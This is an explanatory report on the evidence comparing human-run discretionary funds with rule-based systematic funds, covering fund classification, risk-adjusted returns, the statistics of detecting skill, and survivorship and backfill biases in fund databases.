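# Where human judgment still adds value over models: the evidence from investment funds

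## What are discretionary and systematic funds, and how are they compared?

An investment fund pools money from many people or institutions and invests it for them. In a discretionary fund, people make the day-to-day investment decisions. For example, an analyst studies a company, and a portfolio manager decides when to buy and sell its shares. In a systematic fund, a computer applies rules that determine the trades, with little or no daily human intervention. Both kinds of fund report their returns, some over decades, so they offer one of the longest measured comparisons between people's decisions and those they have delegated to machines.

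Most of the evidence comes from mutual funds and hedge funds. A mutual fund is a registered company that pools money from many investors and holds stocks, bonds and similar assets under a registered adviser, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) guide *Mutual Fund*. A hedge fund is a private, unregistered fund that generally accepts only wealthy or institutional investors and has more freedom to borrow and to sell securities it does not own, according to the SEC guide *Hedge Funds*. Hedge funds face fewer disclosure rules, so researchers who study them rely on commercial databases that the funds report to.

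### Two ends of a range

*Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) used the definitions above to compare more than 9,000 hedge funds. All four authors had worked for or advised Man Group, a London firm that runs large systematic funds, so they had an interest in how such funds performed.

Few funds fit either definition exactly. Discretionary managers use databases, valuation models and, more recently, machine learning, while people write the rules that systematic funds follow. As Campbell Harvey writes in an essay for the asset manager Research Affiliates, "We are all quants, but we do not all run systematic portfolios." He considers a portfolio systematic if an algorithm generates its trades and discretionary if a person does, however many quantitative tools that person consults. *Systematic vs. Discretionary* (2017), from AQR, a large systematic manager, adds that both kinds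 can start from similar, economically sensible inputs and use them differently.

Data providers use cutoffs to separate systematic programs from discretionary ones. BarclayHedge requires a trading program to be at least 95% systematic to enter its *Systematic Traders Index*, but only 65% discretionary to enter its discretionary index, according to *About the Discretionary Traders Index*. A program split evenly between the two approaches qualifies for neither. In 2023 the systematic index held 325 programs and the discretionary index held 84.

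Harvey and colleagues had to build their own classifier because their database, from Hedge Fund Research (HFR), does not sort equity funds, which trade company shares, into systematic and discretionary. It does sort macro funds, which trade on economy-wide moves in interest rates, currencies, commodities and stock markets. The researchers looked for words that appeared at least four times as often in the descriptions of systematic macro funds as in those of discretionary ones, and chose six: "algorithm", "approx", "computer", "model", "statistical" and "system". They counted a fund as systematic if its description contained any of these words, and as discretionary otherwise. They left out "quantitative" because it appeared only 1.7 times as often among systematic macro funds.

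This rule agreed only partly with HFR's own labels. It marked as systematic 68% of HFR's systematic macro funds and 18% of its discretionary ones. The authors read the descriptions of the HFR systematic funds that their rule had rejected, generally found no clear sign that a computer made all the decisions, and judged the funds probably mixed. Macro funds' alphas (a measure of skill, explained below) were comparable under either set of labels. HFR had no such labels for equity funds, so the authors could not make the same check there.

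The way a study classifies funds can create its result. Harvey and colleagues object that a 2014 study by Chincarini counted all equity market-neutral funds, which aim to cancel out the movements of the whole market, as "quantitative", the study's word for systematic. The study then found that quantitative funds were more market-neutral.

Another approach is to sort funds by what they hold. *The Buffett Effect* (2026) uses the quarterly holdings reports that large managers file with the SEC. It counts a fund as discretionary if it has filed for at least three years, has filed recently, holds no more than 100 positions on average, and opens or closes no more than 20 positions in an average quarter. These rules admit patient stock pickers but exclude people who trade quickly and funds that have shut down. The sample therefore contains only surviving funds and is narrower than the set of all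 funds where people make the decisions. The paper acknowledges that the limits on breadth and turnover are not sufficient to identify discretionary funds.

### Designing, deciding and reviewing

Both kinds of fund use people and models, so it matters what the people do. They can design a model, make decisions in its place, or review and override its decisions.

The designers of a systematic fund choose its data, rules, markets and risk limits. In its 2021 annual report, the Campbell Strategic Allocation Fund, a systematic futures fund, told investors that its manager, Campbell & Company, could add or drop models and markets at its sole discretion and could modify the models without notifying them. Design mistakes may stay hidden until the fund trades real money. Harvey writes in the Research Affiliates essay that market data are mostly noise and that researchers tend to fit their rules to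 the noise. Such overfit rules look excellent on past data but perform poorly in live trading. Individual designers also have a good deal of power. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) sets out charges that Jian Wu, a former developer at the investment firm Two Sigma, manipulated the firm's trading models to collect millions of dollars in pay.

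AI systems now do some of the work of designing trading strategies. Hedgeweek reports that Man Group's AlphaGPT formulates trading signals, writes the code for them and tests them on historical data, and that the firm has approved several dozen of its signals for live trading. According to the derivatives trade body FIA (2026), Antoine Forterre of Man Group told a conference in June 2026 that the firm's AI agents work alongside human researchers, searching 40 years of data for predictors of performance. In WatersTechnology's *Man Group sees alpha-generating strategies from agentic AI*, the firm's technology chief, Gary Collier, says that human committees still vet AI-generated strategies. People at such a firm are moving from designing strategies toward reviewing them.

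A discretionary manager may study a model's output but still makes the final trading decision.

In human review, a person checks an automated decision and has the power to change or cancel it. Changing or canceling the decision is called an override. At Bridgewater, a large hedge fund manager, a portfolio manager must sign off on any trade that its system suggests, according to McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. Overrides also happen in funds that call themselves systematic. Campbell & Company warned its investors that it might not always recognize when its models' signals "should or should not be used", and that its discretion might affect results significantly, for better or worse. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* describes a case in which an override might help. If a political event that the algorithms leave out is about to move prices, the fund might well hold its positions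 and take major losses. AQR's *We Are Not Just Value Except You Know When We Are* mentions a "rare discretionary tilt" toward value stocks, which are shares that look cheap against measures such as a company's book value.

A fund's published returns do not show how much its models contributed and how much the people who design and override them did. A systematic fund may have a good record because its designers were clever or because a manager switched off a model at the right moment.

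### Factors, alpha and two ratios

Before comparing fund types, researchers remove the part of the return that investors could have had cheaply. If the stock market rises 20% and a fund full of stocks rises 18%, the manager has shown no skill. A factor is a well-known source of return that investors can buy cheaply, such as the whole stock market or recent winners (shares that have lately risen more than others). The standard tool is a regression, a statistical fit of the fund's returns to the factors' returns:

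R = α + β₁F₁ + β₂F₂ + … + ε

Here R is the fund's return in a given month above the short-term interest rate, and each F is the return of one factor in that month. Each β (beta) measures how strongly the fund moves with that factor. If a fund has a beta of 0.4 on the stock market, a 10% rise in the market adds about 4% to the fund's return. The error, ε, is the part of the month's return that the factors do not explain, and it averages zero. Alpha (α) is the return that remains after subtracting what the fund's exposure to the factors would have earned.

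A manager who borrows to double every position doubles the fund's alpha, before the extra costs, but also doubles its risk. Two ratios correct for this by dividing by volatility, the annualized standard deviation of returns. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the short-term interest rate, divided by volatility. The appraisal ratio is alpha divided by the volatility of the part of the return that factors do not explain.

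Take an invented fund that earns 8.4% a year on average while the short-term interest rate is 3%. Its return above interest is 5.4%. If its volatility is 10%, its Sharpe ratio is 5.4 / 10 = 0.54. Suppose the regression then gives these betas:

| Source of return | Beta | Factor's average return per year | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market | 0.40 | 6.0% | 2.4% |
| Recent winners | 0.48 | 2.5% | 1.2% |
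| Alpha | | | 1.8% |
| Total above interest | | | 5.4% |

Two thirds of the return above interest came from factors. To get the appraisal ratio, suppose that the stock market has a volatility of 16%, that recent winners have a volatility of 10%, and that the two move independently. They contribute 0.40 × 16 = 6.4% and 0.48 × 10 = 4.8% to the fund's volatility. Because they are independent, the squares of these contributions add, so the factors together account for √(6.4² + 4.8²) = 8%. The fund's total volatility is 10%, which leaves √(10² − 8²) = 6% unexplained. Dividing the unexplained return of 1.8% by this gives an appraisal ratio of 1.8 / 6 = 0.30.

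A fund's measured alpha depends on which factors the researcher includes. Harvey and colleagues used only factors that were well known by 1996, when their sample began, and easy to implement: stocks, bonds and credit, four trading strategies such as buying recent winners, and one based on stock options. They left out trend following in futures markets, which researchers documented only later, although many systematic macro funds trade on trends. Including it would probably have lowered those funds' alpha. Similarly, Harvey and colleagues note that later research attributed much of Warren Buffett's performance to cheap, low-risk, high-quality shares bought partly with borrowed money, a strategy that looks simple in hindsight. Alpha can also be understated because factor returns ignore trading costs, so a manager who only followed the factors would show a negative alpha.

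### How long it takes to rule out luck

Suppose the invented fund has kept up these numbers for ten years. The standard error of an average, its typical distance from the true value, is σ/√T for T yearly results with volatility σ. For alpha the relevant volatility is the unexplained 6%, so after ten years the standard error is 6%/√10 ≈ 1.9%. That is larger than the alpha, so a fund with no skill could easily have produced this record.

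Dividing alpha by its standard error gives its distance from zero in standard errors:

α / (σ/√T) = A × √T

where A is the appraisal ratio. Researchers usually ask for a distance of at least two, which a fund with no skill would reach, in one direction or the other, about 5% of the time. Setting A × √T equal to 2 gives T = (2/A)². An appraisal ratio of 0.3 therefore needs about 44 years of data. A ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years and a ratio of 1 needs four. The formula is slightly generous, because it treats the betas as known and assumes that the fund's skill never changes, and few funds keep the same managers or the same rules for 44 years.

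Using monthly instead of annual data does not shorten the time needed to detect skill. Monthly data provide twelve times as many observations, but the monthly appraisal ratio is smaller by a factor of √12, and the two effects cancel. More frequent data do improve estimates of volatility and beta, so studies can describe the risks a fund took much more confidently than they can say whether its manager had skill. Harvey and colleagues' sample runs from June 1996 to December 2014. Over that period, a fund's annual appraisal ratio must be about 0.46 to be two standard errors from zero.

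A bar of two standard errors may also be too lenient. Harvey and colleagues call their significance levels "only suggestive", because researchers have tested hundreds of factors and some will look good by chance. Likewise, among 1,000 managers with no skill, about 23 would have an alpha at least two standard errors above zero. The invented fund would need 100 years to clear a bar of three standard errors.

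Averaging over hundreds of funds cancels much of the luck of individual managers, so the better studies compare groups and measure the gap between their alphas. If systematic funds beat discretionary ones by one percentage point a year, and the unexplained part of that gap had a volatility of 5%, the ratio would be 0.2 and, by the same formula, detecting the gap would again take 100 years of data. A study can therefore find "no significant difference" even when the gap is large enough for investors to care about. More data cannot correct errors in the data, such as the absence of failed funds.

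### Why this is indirect evidence about review

Most studies of funds compare people with models, but deciding whether a person should check an automated decision requires comparing a model working alone with the same model plus a reviewer. The two comparisons can give different results. A reviewer could add value even if discretionary funds earn less than systematic ones, by stepping in only on the few occasions when people have information that the model lacks. A reviewer who changes the wrong trades could also do harm, even if discretionary funds earn just as much. Measuring the effect of Bridgewater's sign-off would require the returns on both the trades the system proposed and the trades the managers approved, but fund databases hold only the funds' actual returns.

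*Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026) is a rare test that comes closer, measuring an AI stock-picking system with and without input from human analysts. Among the portfolio-building methods it tried, the best Sharpe ratio was 1.09 without the analysts and 0.11 with them, and every version that included them did worse than the market. However, the study tested combining human and AI judgment more than human review of AI choices. The analysts joined two AI screeners as a third member of the group, and did not check the system's finished choices or change the bad ones. The study tentatively suggests that the analysts overreacted and reversed their positions too quickly in volatile markets.

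## Have discretionary funds earned more than systematic ones?

Neither discretionary nor systematic funds have been shown to earn more. Among hedge funds, systematic macro funds have earned more than discretionary ones, while discretionary equity funds have earned more than systematic ones before adjusting for risk. After the adjustment, the equity gap disappears and the macro gap could be due to luck. Among US mutual funds, the two kinds have had almost the same average alpha. Several studies still find that systematic funds did better, mostly because they cover different funds, classify them differently or adjust for different risks.

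### The largest hedge fund comparison

Harvey and colleagues averaged fund returns month by month to build four indexes: systematic macro, discretionary macro, systematic equity and discretionary equity. The returns, for 1996 to 2014, are net of fees and trading costs. To leave out funds too small for large investors, the researchers required assets of at least $100 million in 2014 and proportionally less in earlier years, down to $10 million in 1996. They also dropped backfilled returns and kept failed funds in the data. Their results, per year, were:

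| | Systematic macro | Discretionary macro | Systematic equity | Discretionary equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return above interest | 5.01% | 2.86% | 2.88% | 4.09% |
| Part explained by factors | 0.16% | 1.29% | 1.77% | 2.87% |
| Alpha | 4.85% | 1.57% | 1.11% | 1.22% |
| Volatility of the unexplained part | 10.9% | 5.1% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| Appraisal ratio | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Systematic macro funds earned 2.15 percentage points a year more than discretionary ones before any adjustment. Factors explain almost none of the systematic funds' return, because two large exposures offset each other. The funds held bonds through a long rise in bond prices, which brought in 2.01 points a year. Their returns also resembled those of a straddle, a pair of options that pays off when the S&P 500 moves far in either direction. Many of these funds follow trends, buying after prices rise and selling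 after they fall, which produces a similar pattern of gains. Straddles lose money on average because investors pay extra for protection against crashes, so the regression counts 3.21 points a year as the cost of that protection and adds them back to alpha.

Most of the systematic macro funds' lead depends on this adjustment. If the other betas stayed the same, dropping it would cut alpha to 1.64% for systematic macro funds and 0.29% for discretionary ones, narrowing the gap from 3.28 to 1.35 percentage points. The adjustment is reasonable, since an investor who wanted the same protection would have had to buy it.

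Systematic macro funds also took more than twice as much unexplained risk. An investor who borrowed to raise the discretionary macro index to the same 10.9% unexplained volatility would have earned an alpha of about 3.4%, before the extra cost of borrowing. That narrows the gap in alpha to about 1.5 points. The appraisal ratios are much closer than the alphas because they divide alpha by unexplained risk.

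Harvey and colleagues tested the macro gap directly by running a regression on the difference between the two indexes. Systematic funds led by 3.28 points of alpha a year, but this was 1.66 standard errors from zero, short of the usual threshold of two for statistical significance. The data are consistent with anything from a small discretionary lead to a systematic lead of about 7 points a year.

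Whether discretionary or systematic equity funds did better depends on the measure. Discretionary funds earned 1.21 points a year more before adjustment, but 0.81 of that came from their larger exposure to the stock market, which rose over the period. Their alpha was only 0.11 points higher, with a standard error of about 1 point, so the study could not have detected a lead of 1.5 points for either side. Systematic funds had the better appraisal ratio because they took less unexplained risk.

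The authors, who had ties to Man Group, wrote the paper partly to answer large investors who avoid systematic funds. They claim only that the two kinds of fund performed similarly after adjustment, and report that neither gap was significant. Adding trend following to the factors would probably have narrowed the gap between discretionary and systematic macro funds.

### Hedge fund studies that put systematic funds ahead

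Chuang and Kuan (2025), in *Classifying Hedge Fund Strategies with Large Language Models*, used the same HFR database for 1994 to 2015 and found higher average alphas among systematic funds. They trained FinBERT, a language model for financial text, on descriptions of macro funds that HFR had already labeled systematic or discretionary. On 337 descriptions held back from training, the model matched HFR's label 93% of the time. They then used it to classify equity funds the same way.

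The paper's returns need rescaling before they can be compared with those in other studies. The tables give an average return above interest of 45.59% for discretionary funds and 44.95% for systematic ones, and the text describes an alpha gap of 27 percentage points. No broad group of hedge funds earns returns that high. The same tables put percent signs on skewness and kurtosis, which describe the shape of a distribution and have no unit. The figures make sense as monthly percentages multiplied by 100. Read that way, the discretionary average is 0.46% a month, or about 5.5% a year.

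On this reading, the results are close to those of Harvey and colleagues. With seven factors, systematic macro funds led discretionary ones by 0.27 points a month, or 3.2 points a year, compared with 3.28 in the earlier study. Systematic equity funds led by about 0.9 points a year, whereas Harvey and colleagues found that they trailed by 0.11. The two equity estimates differ by about one standard error. The studies share a database and most of their years, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Chuang and Kuan also don't test whether luck could explain the differences in average alpha.

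The typical systematic and discretionary equity funds did about equally well, with median seven-factor alphas of 0.16% and 0.15% a month respectively. The average for discretionary funds was lower because some of them did very badly. In Fundamental Value, the largest of the four equity categories, discretionary funds did better than systematic ones under all five factor models, by 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points a year. The paper's text lists this category among those where systematic funds did better, but its table contradicts that.

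Chuang and Kuan also counted the funds whose alphas were too high to attribute to chance, using a procedure that keeps the expected share of false positives below 5%. In macro, 15% of discretionary funds passed but only 10% of systematic ones, although systematic funds had the higher average alpha. This is probably because the systematic funds' returns were more volatile, which makes skill harder to detect. Systematic funds earned more but had almost the same average Sharpe ratio, so they must have taken more risk. In equity, 25% of systematic funds passed, compared with 23% of discretionary ones.

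*The Impact of Quantitative Methods on Hedge Fund Performance* (Chincarini, 2014) also found systematic funds ahead, by up to 0.72 points a year. In an earlier draft, *A Comparison of Quantitative and Qualitative Hedge Funds* (Chincarini, 2009), the overall systematic lead came from diversified macro funds, where systematic funds clearly beat their discretionary counterparts. Most equity and currency comparisons in that draft found small and insignificant differences, and discretionary growth-stock funds beat systematic market-neutral ones.

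In the draft, Chincarini also tested for market timing with a regression variable that is positive in months when the stock market does worse than the short-term interest rate and zero otherwise. Systematic funds did better in such months, and including the variable lowered their alpha to 0.04 to 0.30 points a month below that of discretionary funds. Harvey and colleagues' straddle also pays off when markets fall sharply, yet including it raised the alpha of systematic funds. Chincarini's variable is never negative, so it represents protection that costs nothing, and the benefit of that protection counts as timing instead of alpha. A straddle costs money, and the cost a fund avoids counts toward its alpha. The same behavior in falling markets can therefore produce opposite rankings by alpha.

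### Do more automated funds do better?

Grobys, Kolari and Niang (2022), in *Man versus machine*, sorted hedge funds into four levels of automation rather than just discretionary and systematic. A portfolio that bought the most automated funds and bet against those with the most human involvement earned at least 0.5% a month, or about 6% a year.

This is the largest lead for automation in any of these studies, but the top group may have little in common with an ordinary systematic fund. *Artificial intelligence and hedge fund performance* (Niang, 2021), a master's thesis that Grobys supervised, also sorted funds into four groups: discretionary, systematic, a combination of the two, and those using AI and machine learning. It covered only funds trading US shares, from the Preqin database, and found that the AI group outperformed. If the published article used the same groups, its result shows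 that one kind of model had an advantage, not that following rules beats using judgment.

Later data suggest that this advantage did not last. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) identified hedge funds whose strategy descriptions mention using AI to make predictions and generate trading signals. These funds beat other hedge funds by about 0.5 percentage points a month before 2017, but their lead has since been indistinguishable from zero, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026). Early adopters lost their lead too. AI funds beat non-AI funds run by the same adviser by about 0.35 percentage points a month, so the lead did not come only from better-run firms adopting AI. Niang's thesis found a persistent lead in its subperiods, but it studied equity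 funds, whereas most of the AI funds in the later study trade across many markets.

The funds that Chen and colleagues call non-AI include both discretionary funds and ordinary systematic ones, so their study mainly compares newer methods with older ones. Discretionary managers can also benefit from AI without handing over their decisions. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI after ChatGPT appeared in 2022 earned 3 to 5% a year more than those that did not, after adjusting for risk. To check whether the tool itself mattered, Sheng looked at ChatGPT outages, when users lost access without warning.

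### Mutual funds and institutional accounts

Mutual funds provide a useful check because they have stricter disclosure rules. *Do machines beat humans?* (Miguel and Chen, 2021) compares 217 systematic (or "quantitative") US equity funds with 3,698 discretionary ones from 2000 to 2019. It uses the classification of the data provider Lipper, which counts a fund as systematic only if a rules-based mathematical model starts its buy and sell decisions.

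After fees, the average alpha was −0.33% a quarter for systematic funds and −0.30% for discretionary ones, an insignificant difference. Both thus trailed the factors by more than 1% a year. Systematic funds charged 0.11 percentage points a year less, so before fees they trailed discretionary funds by roughly 0.2 points a year.

Miguel and Chen mainly studied whether good performance lasts. They ranked funds by their return over the past year and tracked each fifth of the ranking through the next quarter. In the top fifth, systematic funds earned 0.46 points a quarter less alpha than discretionary funds, and the researchers concluded that machines have less skill than human managers. That conclusion rests on a small number of systematic funds, because the sample held 60 in 2000 and 188 in 2019. If they were spread evenly through the ranking, the top fifth contained between about 12 and 38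 of them. The researchers found no similar disadvantage for systematic funds in the rest of the ranking, including among the worst performers.

Earlier mutual fund studies have mixed results. Miguel and Chen cite two in which systematic funds did better, but one included only 22 such funds and the other only 32. Wermers, Yao and Zhao (2012) found that traditional stock selection did better, and Zhao (2006) found no overall difference.

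A fund's size may also affect the ranking. Evans, Rohleder and colleagues (2023), in *Diseconomies of scale in quantitative and fundamental investment styles*, studied separate accounts, which are portfolios run for one client, usually an institution. Managers of these accounts report whether they use quantitative or fundamental methods, so the researchers did not have to infer the style from text. Performance worsened more with size in the fundamental accounts, partly because the quantitative accounts held more diversified portfolios of easily traded shares and so could grow with less effect on the prices they paid. Giving every fund equal weight, as Harvey and colleagues did, may therefore make discretionary managers look better than weighting funds by their assets would.

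### How sorting changes the comparison

Three of the hedge fund studies started from the same HFR equity categories but divided the funds differently into discretionary and systematic. The table gives the share of funds in each category that each study classified as systematic. The figures for Chuang and Kuan cover only funds with at least 36 consecutive months of returns.

| HFR equity category | Chincarini | Harvey and colleagues | Chuang and Kuan |
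|---|---|---|---|
| Equity Market Neutral | 100% | 49% | 66% |
| Quantitative Directional | 100% | 41% | 66% |
| Fundamental Value | 0% | 18% | 24% |
| Fundamental Growth | 0% | 14% | 16% |

Chincarini sorts whole categories of funds, so the comparison is partly between market-neutral investing and picking growth stocks. The other two methods classify each fund by its description, which separates a fund's method from its strategy more cleanly. Harvey and colleagues' rule is transparent but may miss systematic funds whose descriptions use other words. The language model uses the whole description and needs no hand-picked words, but it was trained on macro funds. It has 93% agreement with HFR's macro labels, but its accuracy on equity funds is unknown because nobody has labeled those funds independently.

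Mutual fund researchers also have trouble identifying which funds are systematic. Miguel and Chen point out that two groups searched fund prospectuses for signs of quantitative methods over similar periods, but one counted 465 systematic funds at the end of 2015 and the other counted 168. One reason is that the word "quantitative" also appears in the prospectuses of funds that use a simple numerical screen and leave the final choice to a person.

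Even a perfect reading of a fund's description could misclassify the fund if the description were wrong. In *Hedge Fund Performance, Classification with Machine Learning, and Managerial Implications*, Platanakis, Stafylas and colleagues (2025) grouped 1,250 hedge funds by the pattern of their returns and found that the groups only modestly matched the strategies the funds had declared. A manager can change strategy without announcing it, and the database may keep showing the old description.

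Misclassifying funds tends to hide real differences, because mixing some discretionary funds into the systematic group, and some systematic funds into the discretionary group, moves each group's average toward the other's. The macro result held under both HFR's labels and Harvey and colleagues' own, so misclassification probably did not create or erase it. Misclassification could still be hiding a real difference between discretionary and systematic equity funds.

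### How long a verdict would take

The main obstacle is that the performance gaps are small compared with the luck in the returns, and better labels would not change that. Harvey and colleagues found that the returns of systematic and discretionary funds in the same market had correlations of 0.6 to 0.9, where 1 means the two move in perfect step, so the strategies are more alike than their descriptions suggest. This correlation makes the comparison easier, because luck that affects both groups cancels out in the difference between their returns.

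Over T years, each appraisal ratio has a standard error of about 1/√T. If the two unexplained returns have correlation ρ (rho), the standard error of the gap between the ratios is about

√(2(1 − ρ)/T)

For a gap of size d to reach two standard errors, the data must therefore cover

T = 8(1 − ρ)/d²

years. For macro funds, d is 0.44 − 0.31 = 0.13. With a correlation of 0.6, used here as an illustration, T = 8 × 0.4 / 0.13² ≈ 190 years. At the top of the reported range, 0.9, it would still take about 47 years. The equity gap of 0.10 would need 320 years at a correlation of 0.6.

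The sample covers fewer than 19 years. With a correlation of 0.6, the gap between the two appraisal ratios would have had to be about 0.41 to reach two standard errors. That is almost as large as the appraisal ratio of the best group, systematic macro funds. So the finding that the two kinds of fund performed similarly rules out only a very large lead for either.

Rankings are even less stable over shorter periods, and a comparison over three or five years could easily have favored either kind of fund. In Chincarini's 2009 draft, systematic funds earned more in the 1990s and discretionary funds more from 2000 to 2009, before adjustment for risk. Hedgeweek reported that in 2021 discretionary macro funds gained 1% while computer-run futures funds gained 9%, reversing the pattern of the preceding years.

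Performance varies much more among managers of the same kind than between systematic and discretionary managers. Across the four groups, Harvey and colleagues found that a fund a quarter of the way from the top had an alpha 5.9 to 10.5 percentage points a year higher than one a quarter of the way from the bottom. The spread was similar for systematic and discretionary funds, contrary to the common belief among investors that systematic funds are all alike. Evidence on AI funds is less settled. Chen and colleagues found in 2026 that AI funds' returns move together less than those of other hedge funds, with an average correlation between pairs of funds of 0.02 against 0.12, but the 2025 draft of *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* had reported that they move together more.

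Luck alone can produce a large part of the spread between managers. If every fund in a group had the same skill, an unexplained volatility of 10% and a five-year record, the standard error of each fund's alpha would be 10%/√5 ≈ 4.5%. The middle half of the measured alphas would then span about 6 percentage points a year.

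## How far do dead and unreported funds distort the comparison?

Leaving out dead and unreported funds makes the average hedge fund's returns look several percentage points a year higher than they were. Much of that error probably affects discretionary and systematic funds alike, so it cancels when researchers compare them. The remaining error is probably about one point a year or less, and the best evidence, from futures funds, suggests that it favors discretionary funds. Tests of trading models have a similar weakness, because researchers tend to keep only the models that worked.

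### Funds that die

Hedge funds report to databases voluntarily, and a fund that closes stops reporting. If its record then disappears, the average return of the remaining funds is too high, because closed funds have usually done badly. This is survivorship bias.

The bias can also change a ranking if one kind of fund dies more often. Suppose that discretionary and systematic funds both truly earn 2% a year:

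| Invented example | Discretionary | Systematic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of funds that die | 30% | 10% |
| Return of survivors | 5% | 3% |
| Return of dead funds | −5% | −7% |
| Average of all funds | 2% | 2% |

A researcher who had data only on surviving funds would report 5% for discretionary funds and 3% for systematic ones, and would wrongly conclude that people beat models by two percentage points a year.

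If a share d of funds die, survivors earn S and dead funds earn D, the true average is (1 − d)S + dD. The survivors' average is therefore too high by

d × (S − D)

In the example, S − D is 10 points for both kinds of fund, so the bias is 0.3 × 10 = 3 points for discretionary funds and 0.1 × 10 = 1 point for systematic ones. Systematic funds would therefore appear to trail by one point even if they had actually earned one point more.

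Estimates of the bias vary with the type of fund and with what counts as a dead fund. Liang (2010), in *Hedge Funds The Living and the Dead*, put it at over 2% a year for hedge funds and found that it differs by investment style. The bias is smaller for mutual funds. Carhart (1997), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, cites two estimates of 0.2% a year, and one of 1.4% for a sample limited to funds that had survived ten years.

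The major hedge fund databases have kept records of dead funds only since 1994, and some gaps remain. *Hidden Survivorship in Hedge Fund Returns* (Aggarwal and Jorion, 2010) traced one gap to the merger of the TASS and Tremont databases. About 60% of the funds that TASS added between April 1999 and November 2001 were probably survivors from Tremont, which raised their average return by more than 5 percentage points a year.

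A database that records almost no fund deaths is also suspect. *Hedge Fund Performance* (Joenväärä, Kauppila and colleagues, 2019) compared death rates across seven databases and found implausibly low rates in the early years of four. Preqin's death rates did not reach normal levels until 2013. Niang's thesis, which found that AI funds did better, used Preqin, so any pre-2013 returns in the thesis probably have survivorship bias.

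### Which kind of fund dies more often?

At least among futures funds, discretionary funds die more often than systematic ones. In *Survival of Commodity Trading Advisors*, Arnold, Kosowski and Zaffaroni studied commodity trading advisors (CTAs), the managers who run futures funds, from 1994 to 2009. They classified the funds as systematic or discretionary by hand, using the funds' own descriptions, websites and private sources.

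They also distinguished funds that failed from funds that left the database for other reasons. Their database, BarclayHedge, moves a fund to its "graveyard" after three months without a report, but the fund may have merged, changed its name or stopped reporting. They first looked for signs that a fund had closed, such as shrinking assets. They counted a closed fund as a failure only if it had also lost money or suffered an unusually large fall, and they contacted many of the funds to check the results.

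| | Discretionary | Systematic |
|---|---|---|
| Left the database, per year | 21.6% | 16.0% |
| Failed, per year | 12.6% | 10.4% |
| Left, without funds under $10 million | 10.8% | 7.8% |
| Failed, without funds under $10 million | 5.9% | 4.1% |
| Median life | 8 years | 12 years |

Arnold and colleagues had expected systematic funds to last longer because a computer does not panic or cling to losing positions. Their data do not test that explanation. Systematic funds can also take in more money and spread it over more markets, and large systematic funds had the best odds of survival.

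If these failure rates stayed constant, 74% of discretionary futures funds and 67% of systematic ones would fail within ten years. Malkiel and Saha estimated in 2005 that live hedge funds earned 8.4 percentage points a year more than dead ones. If that gap applied to both kinds of futures fund, a survivors-only comparison would favor discretionary funds by roughly 0.6 points a year (0.07 × 8.4). That is smaller than the 3.28-point lead of systematic macro funds but larger than the 0.11-point lead of discretionary equity funds.

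There are no equally good data for equity hedge funds, because the researchers who classified them compared returns, not death rates. Even among futures funds, estimates of the death rate depend heavily on the database. Arnold and colleagues cite two studies of similar periods. One found that 27.8% of CTAs disappeared each year, and the other found 12.0%.

### Returns from before a fund joined

Backfill bias comes from returns a fund earned before it joined a database. Suppose a firm opens three small funds with its own money. Two lose money, and the firm closes them without ever listing them. The third does well for three years, so the firm lists it in a database to attract investors and adds its returns from those years. The database now includes the third fund's gains but not the other two funds' losses.

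Backfill bias is the difference between a fund's average annual returns before and after it joined a database, multiplied by the share of its record that predates joining. A fund that earned 15% a year for two years before joining and 5% a year for the next six averages 7.5%, which is (15 − 5) × 2/8 = 2.5 points too high.

Researchers usually correct for this by deleting the first 12 or 24 months of every fund's record. Jorion and Schwarz (2017), in *The Fix is In*, tested that method against the dates on which funds had actually joined. In the TASS database, the average annual return changed as follows:

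| Correction | Average return |
|---|---|
| None | 10.16% |
| Delete first 12 months | 9.11% |
| Delete first 24 months | 8.82% |
| Delete first 36 months | 8.76% |
| Delete everything before the listing date | 5.66% |

About 40% of all returns in the TASS and HFR databases came from before the funds joined. Deleting the first 12 months of each fund's returns removes less than a quarter of the resulting bias. The median fund had only 16 months of these earlier returns, but about 10% had more than six years. A fixed cut removes too little from that 10% and throws away good data from other funds.

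Managers had also listed their funds after strong performance. The average alpha, measured against four stock market factors, was 0.77% a month before listing and −0.05% afterward. Jorion and Schwarz attribute much of the earlier alpha to luck. They also found that the apparent advantage of small and young funds largely disappeared once they used the listing dates, because funds are small and young during their best unlisted years.

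Some databases do not record listing dates, so Jorion and Schwarz devised a way to infer them. Vendors number funds roughly in the order in which they join, so funds with neighboring numbers probably joined together, at a time when all of them were operating. In one group of five, the last fund to start began in July 2008 and the first to stop did so in January 2011, so the group must have joined between those dates. Adding the typical delay of five months to July 2008 gave an estimate of December 2008, and the true date was late November 2008.

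The two studies that compared hedge funds in HFR handled this bias differently. Harvey and colleagues dropped all data from before each fund's listing date, and their sample starts in June 1996, a month after HFR's listing dates begin. Chuang and Kuan started in 1994 and deleted only the first 12 months. Jorion and Schwarz put the full bias in HFR at about 3.5 points a year, so the average returns in Chuang and Kuan's study may still be two or three points too high.

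Leftover backfill would affect the comparison only if one kind of fund had more of it. Futures funds (CTAs), most of which are systematic, may have more. Jorion and Schwarz cite early studies that put the average period before listing at 27 months for CTAs and 12 to 15 months for hedge funds. This could inflate the lead of systematic macro funds. However, Harvey and colleagues, who used the better correction, found almost the same lead as Chuang and Kuan, so backfill probably did not create it.

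Mutual funds have backfill too, because fund companies try out new funds in private before offering them to the public. Jorion and Schwarz cite a 2010 study by Evans, which found that 23% of US stock funds started this way and that the practice inflated their risk-adjusted returns by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points a year.

### Funds that choose where and when to report

A fund can also list in one database and not another. Joenväärä and colleagues merged seven databases and found 26,432 funds, 48.3% of which appeared in only one. Those funds earned 2.46 points a year less than the average fund, while funds in all seven earned 5.62 points more. Because good performers list more widely, the average return in each of the three best databases was 0.58 to 1.25 points a year higher than in the merged data. Harvey and colleagues and Chuang and Kuan both used HFR alone, although it is the single database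 that Joenväärä and colleagues recommend.

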